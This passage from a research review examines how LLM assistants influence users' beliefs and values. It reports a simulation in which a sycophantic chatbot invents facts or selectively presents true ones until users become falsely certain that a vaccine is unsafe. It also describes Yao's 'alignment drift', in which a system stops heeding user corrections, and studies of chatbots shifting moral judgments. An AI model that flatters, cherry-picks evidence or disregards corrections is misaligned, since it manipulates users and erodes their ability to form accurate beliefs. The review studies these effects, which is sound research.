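A user starts with even odds on whether a vaccine is safe, and in fact it is. In each round she voices an opinion, with a probability that matches her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. She updates her belief with Bayes' rule, so each report shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5. She becomes 99% sure that the vaccine is unsafe once she has heard 12 more reports against it than for it.

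An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, so 60% of its reports support the truth, and she very rarely gets that far. A sycophantic chatbot picks the fact that best supports what she just said. Even if it never lies, it can find a fact against the vaccine in $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%, of rounds. So when she voices doubts, most of what she hears supports them, which makes her more likely to voice them again.

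When the chatbot always flattered and could invent facts, half the simulated users became 99% sure of a false claim. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced that rate, and so did telling users that it might be sycophantic. Even with both measures, false certainty was more common than with an impartial chatbot. Users who had been warned were more vulnerable to selectively presented true facts than to invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

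The result depends on three assumptions. The chatbot is the user's only source of evidence, her opinion determines which facts it shows her, and an uninformed user believes it picks facts at random. The informed user does better because she doesn't believe this. Chandra and colleagues see their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but real people, unlike her, can consult other sources, such as a doctor.

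### Theory: alignment drift

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes how the model's side of the conversation could go wrong. Yao uses "alignment drift" to mean that replies gradually depend less on the user's current message and more on the history, while still seeming helpful.

Yao distinguishes the literal content of a message (signal A) from what the system infers from context (signal B). "I'm tired and I don't want to write this report" is literally a refusal, but a system with information that the user fears losing their job might infer that they want an easier way to write it. The system's reply stays in the conversation and informs its next inference. Yao describes three stages of this process. At first, the user often corrects the system. Later, it seems to understand them and they correct it less. In the last stage, corrections stop working, and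 the system may even treat them as further evidence for what it has already inferred.

According to Yao, drift can slow down but can't reverse unless the user resets the conversation or leaves. This assumes that the system selects replies that keep the user talking, and that old inferences continue to influence it after a correction. Neither has to be true of every assistant. In simulations, PAHF replaced outdated notes after clear corrections, and SDPO reversed a preference it had learned. In Yang's lock-in experiments, the history often overrode a clear request, which fits Yao's account better.

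The framework is qualitative, and Yao acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested it. Yao cites the vaccine-style simulation as evidence that drift occurs even with an ideal user, but the chatbot in that simulation fails in nearly the opposite way. It follows the user's latest message too closely, whereas Yao's system stops taking it into account.

### Attitudes, beliefs and values

Most of the measured changes are in users' attitudes towards AI or other people, such as seeing a chatbot as a friend. Colin could come to see his assistant as a friend and still want to hear about every serious risk.

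His beliefs could also change while his values stay the same. If reassuring replies wrongly convince him that his blood pressure is under control, he may ask for fewer warnings even though his standard for when he needs one hasn't changed. Carroll's $\theta$ combines beliefs and preferences, so the formal model alone doesn't distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in values.

A few experiments have looked more directly at values or moral judgments. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 people write advice on three dilemmas and complete part of a standard value questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written text instead.

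Right after the conversation, people gave more weight to personal goals such as success, relative to social ones such as security and caring for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with the control group. By the next dilemma, which people handled without AI, the shift had almost disappeared. Researchers who survey people straight after a chat could therefore mistake a temporary shift for a lasting change.

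The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts the chatbot had argued for judging more leniently had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

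High ratings also tend to fall by chance when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Despite the paper's title, the result concerns judgments of particular acts. The effect did not reliably extend to how severely people wanted to punish those acts, so it is weak evidence that their broader standards changed.

### What a trial would have to measure

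None of these trials measured changes in values among people who were teaching a model. The Google DeepMind trial came close. Its first questionnaire included two established scales of personal and moral values, but the researchers used the answers to build profiles and did not repeat the scales at the end. PRISM-X found that most people still agreed with their stated wishes after two years, but they had not been using a model trained on their feedback during that time.

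A suitable trial could randomly assign people to an assistant that learns from their feedback, a similar one that accepts feedback but never changes, or no assistant. Beforehand, everyone would complete a questionnaire about their values and judge a set of cases involving the standard they wanted to teach. Colin's cases might include a rare side effect and his brother's smoking. After several months, participants would judge new cases of the same kind.

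Researchers checking whether users' values have changed should test them after a break from the assistant. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a useful schedule in which 124 people judged moral dilemmas alone, then with a model a week later, and alone again two weeks after that.

If $v_0$ and $v_1$ are a group's average answers before and after, the assistant's influence is

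$$(v_1 - v_0)_{\text{assistant}} - (v_1 - v_0)_{\text{no assistant}}$$

Suppose Colin's group moves from 7 to 6 on the risk scale, while the group without an assistant moves from 7 to 6.8. The assistant's influence is then −0.8. If the assistants also end up at 6, they match what their users want now but not what those users wanted in January. Comparing the learning assistant with the one that never changes would show how much of the influence came from the assistant's learning.

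If half the people in a group move up a point and half move down a point, the group's average doesn't change. Researchers should therefore also check whether each person moved towards their own assistant's behaviour.

The trial would still have to find out which changes people endorse. Researchers could give Colin an independent explanation of his health risks, then show him his January answers and examples of how the assistant had presented those risks. If he returned to his January answers after the explanation alone, the assistant had probably changed his beliefs rather than his values. If he kept his new answers after seeing everything, that would be some evidence that he changed his mind for reasons he accepts.
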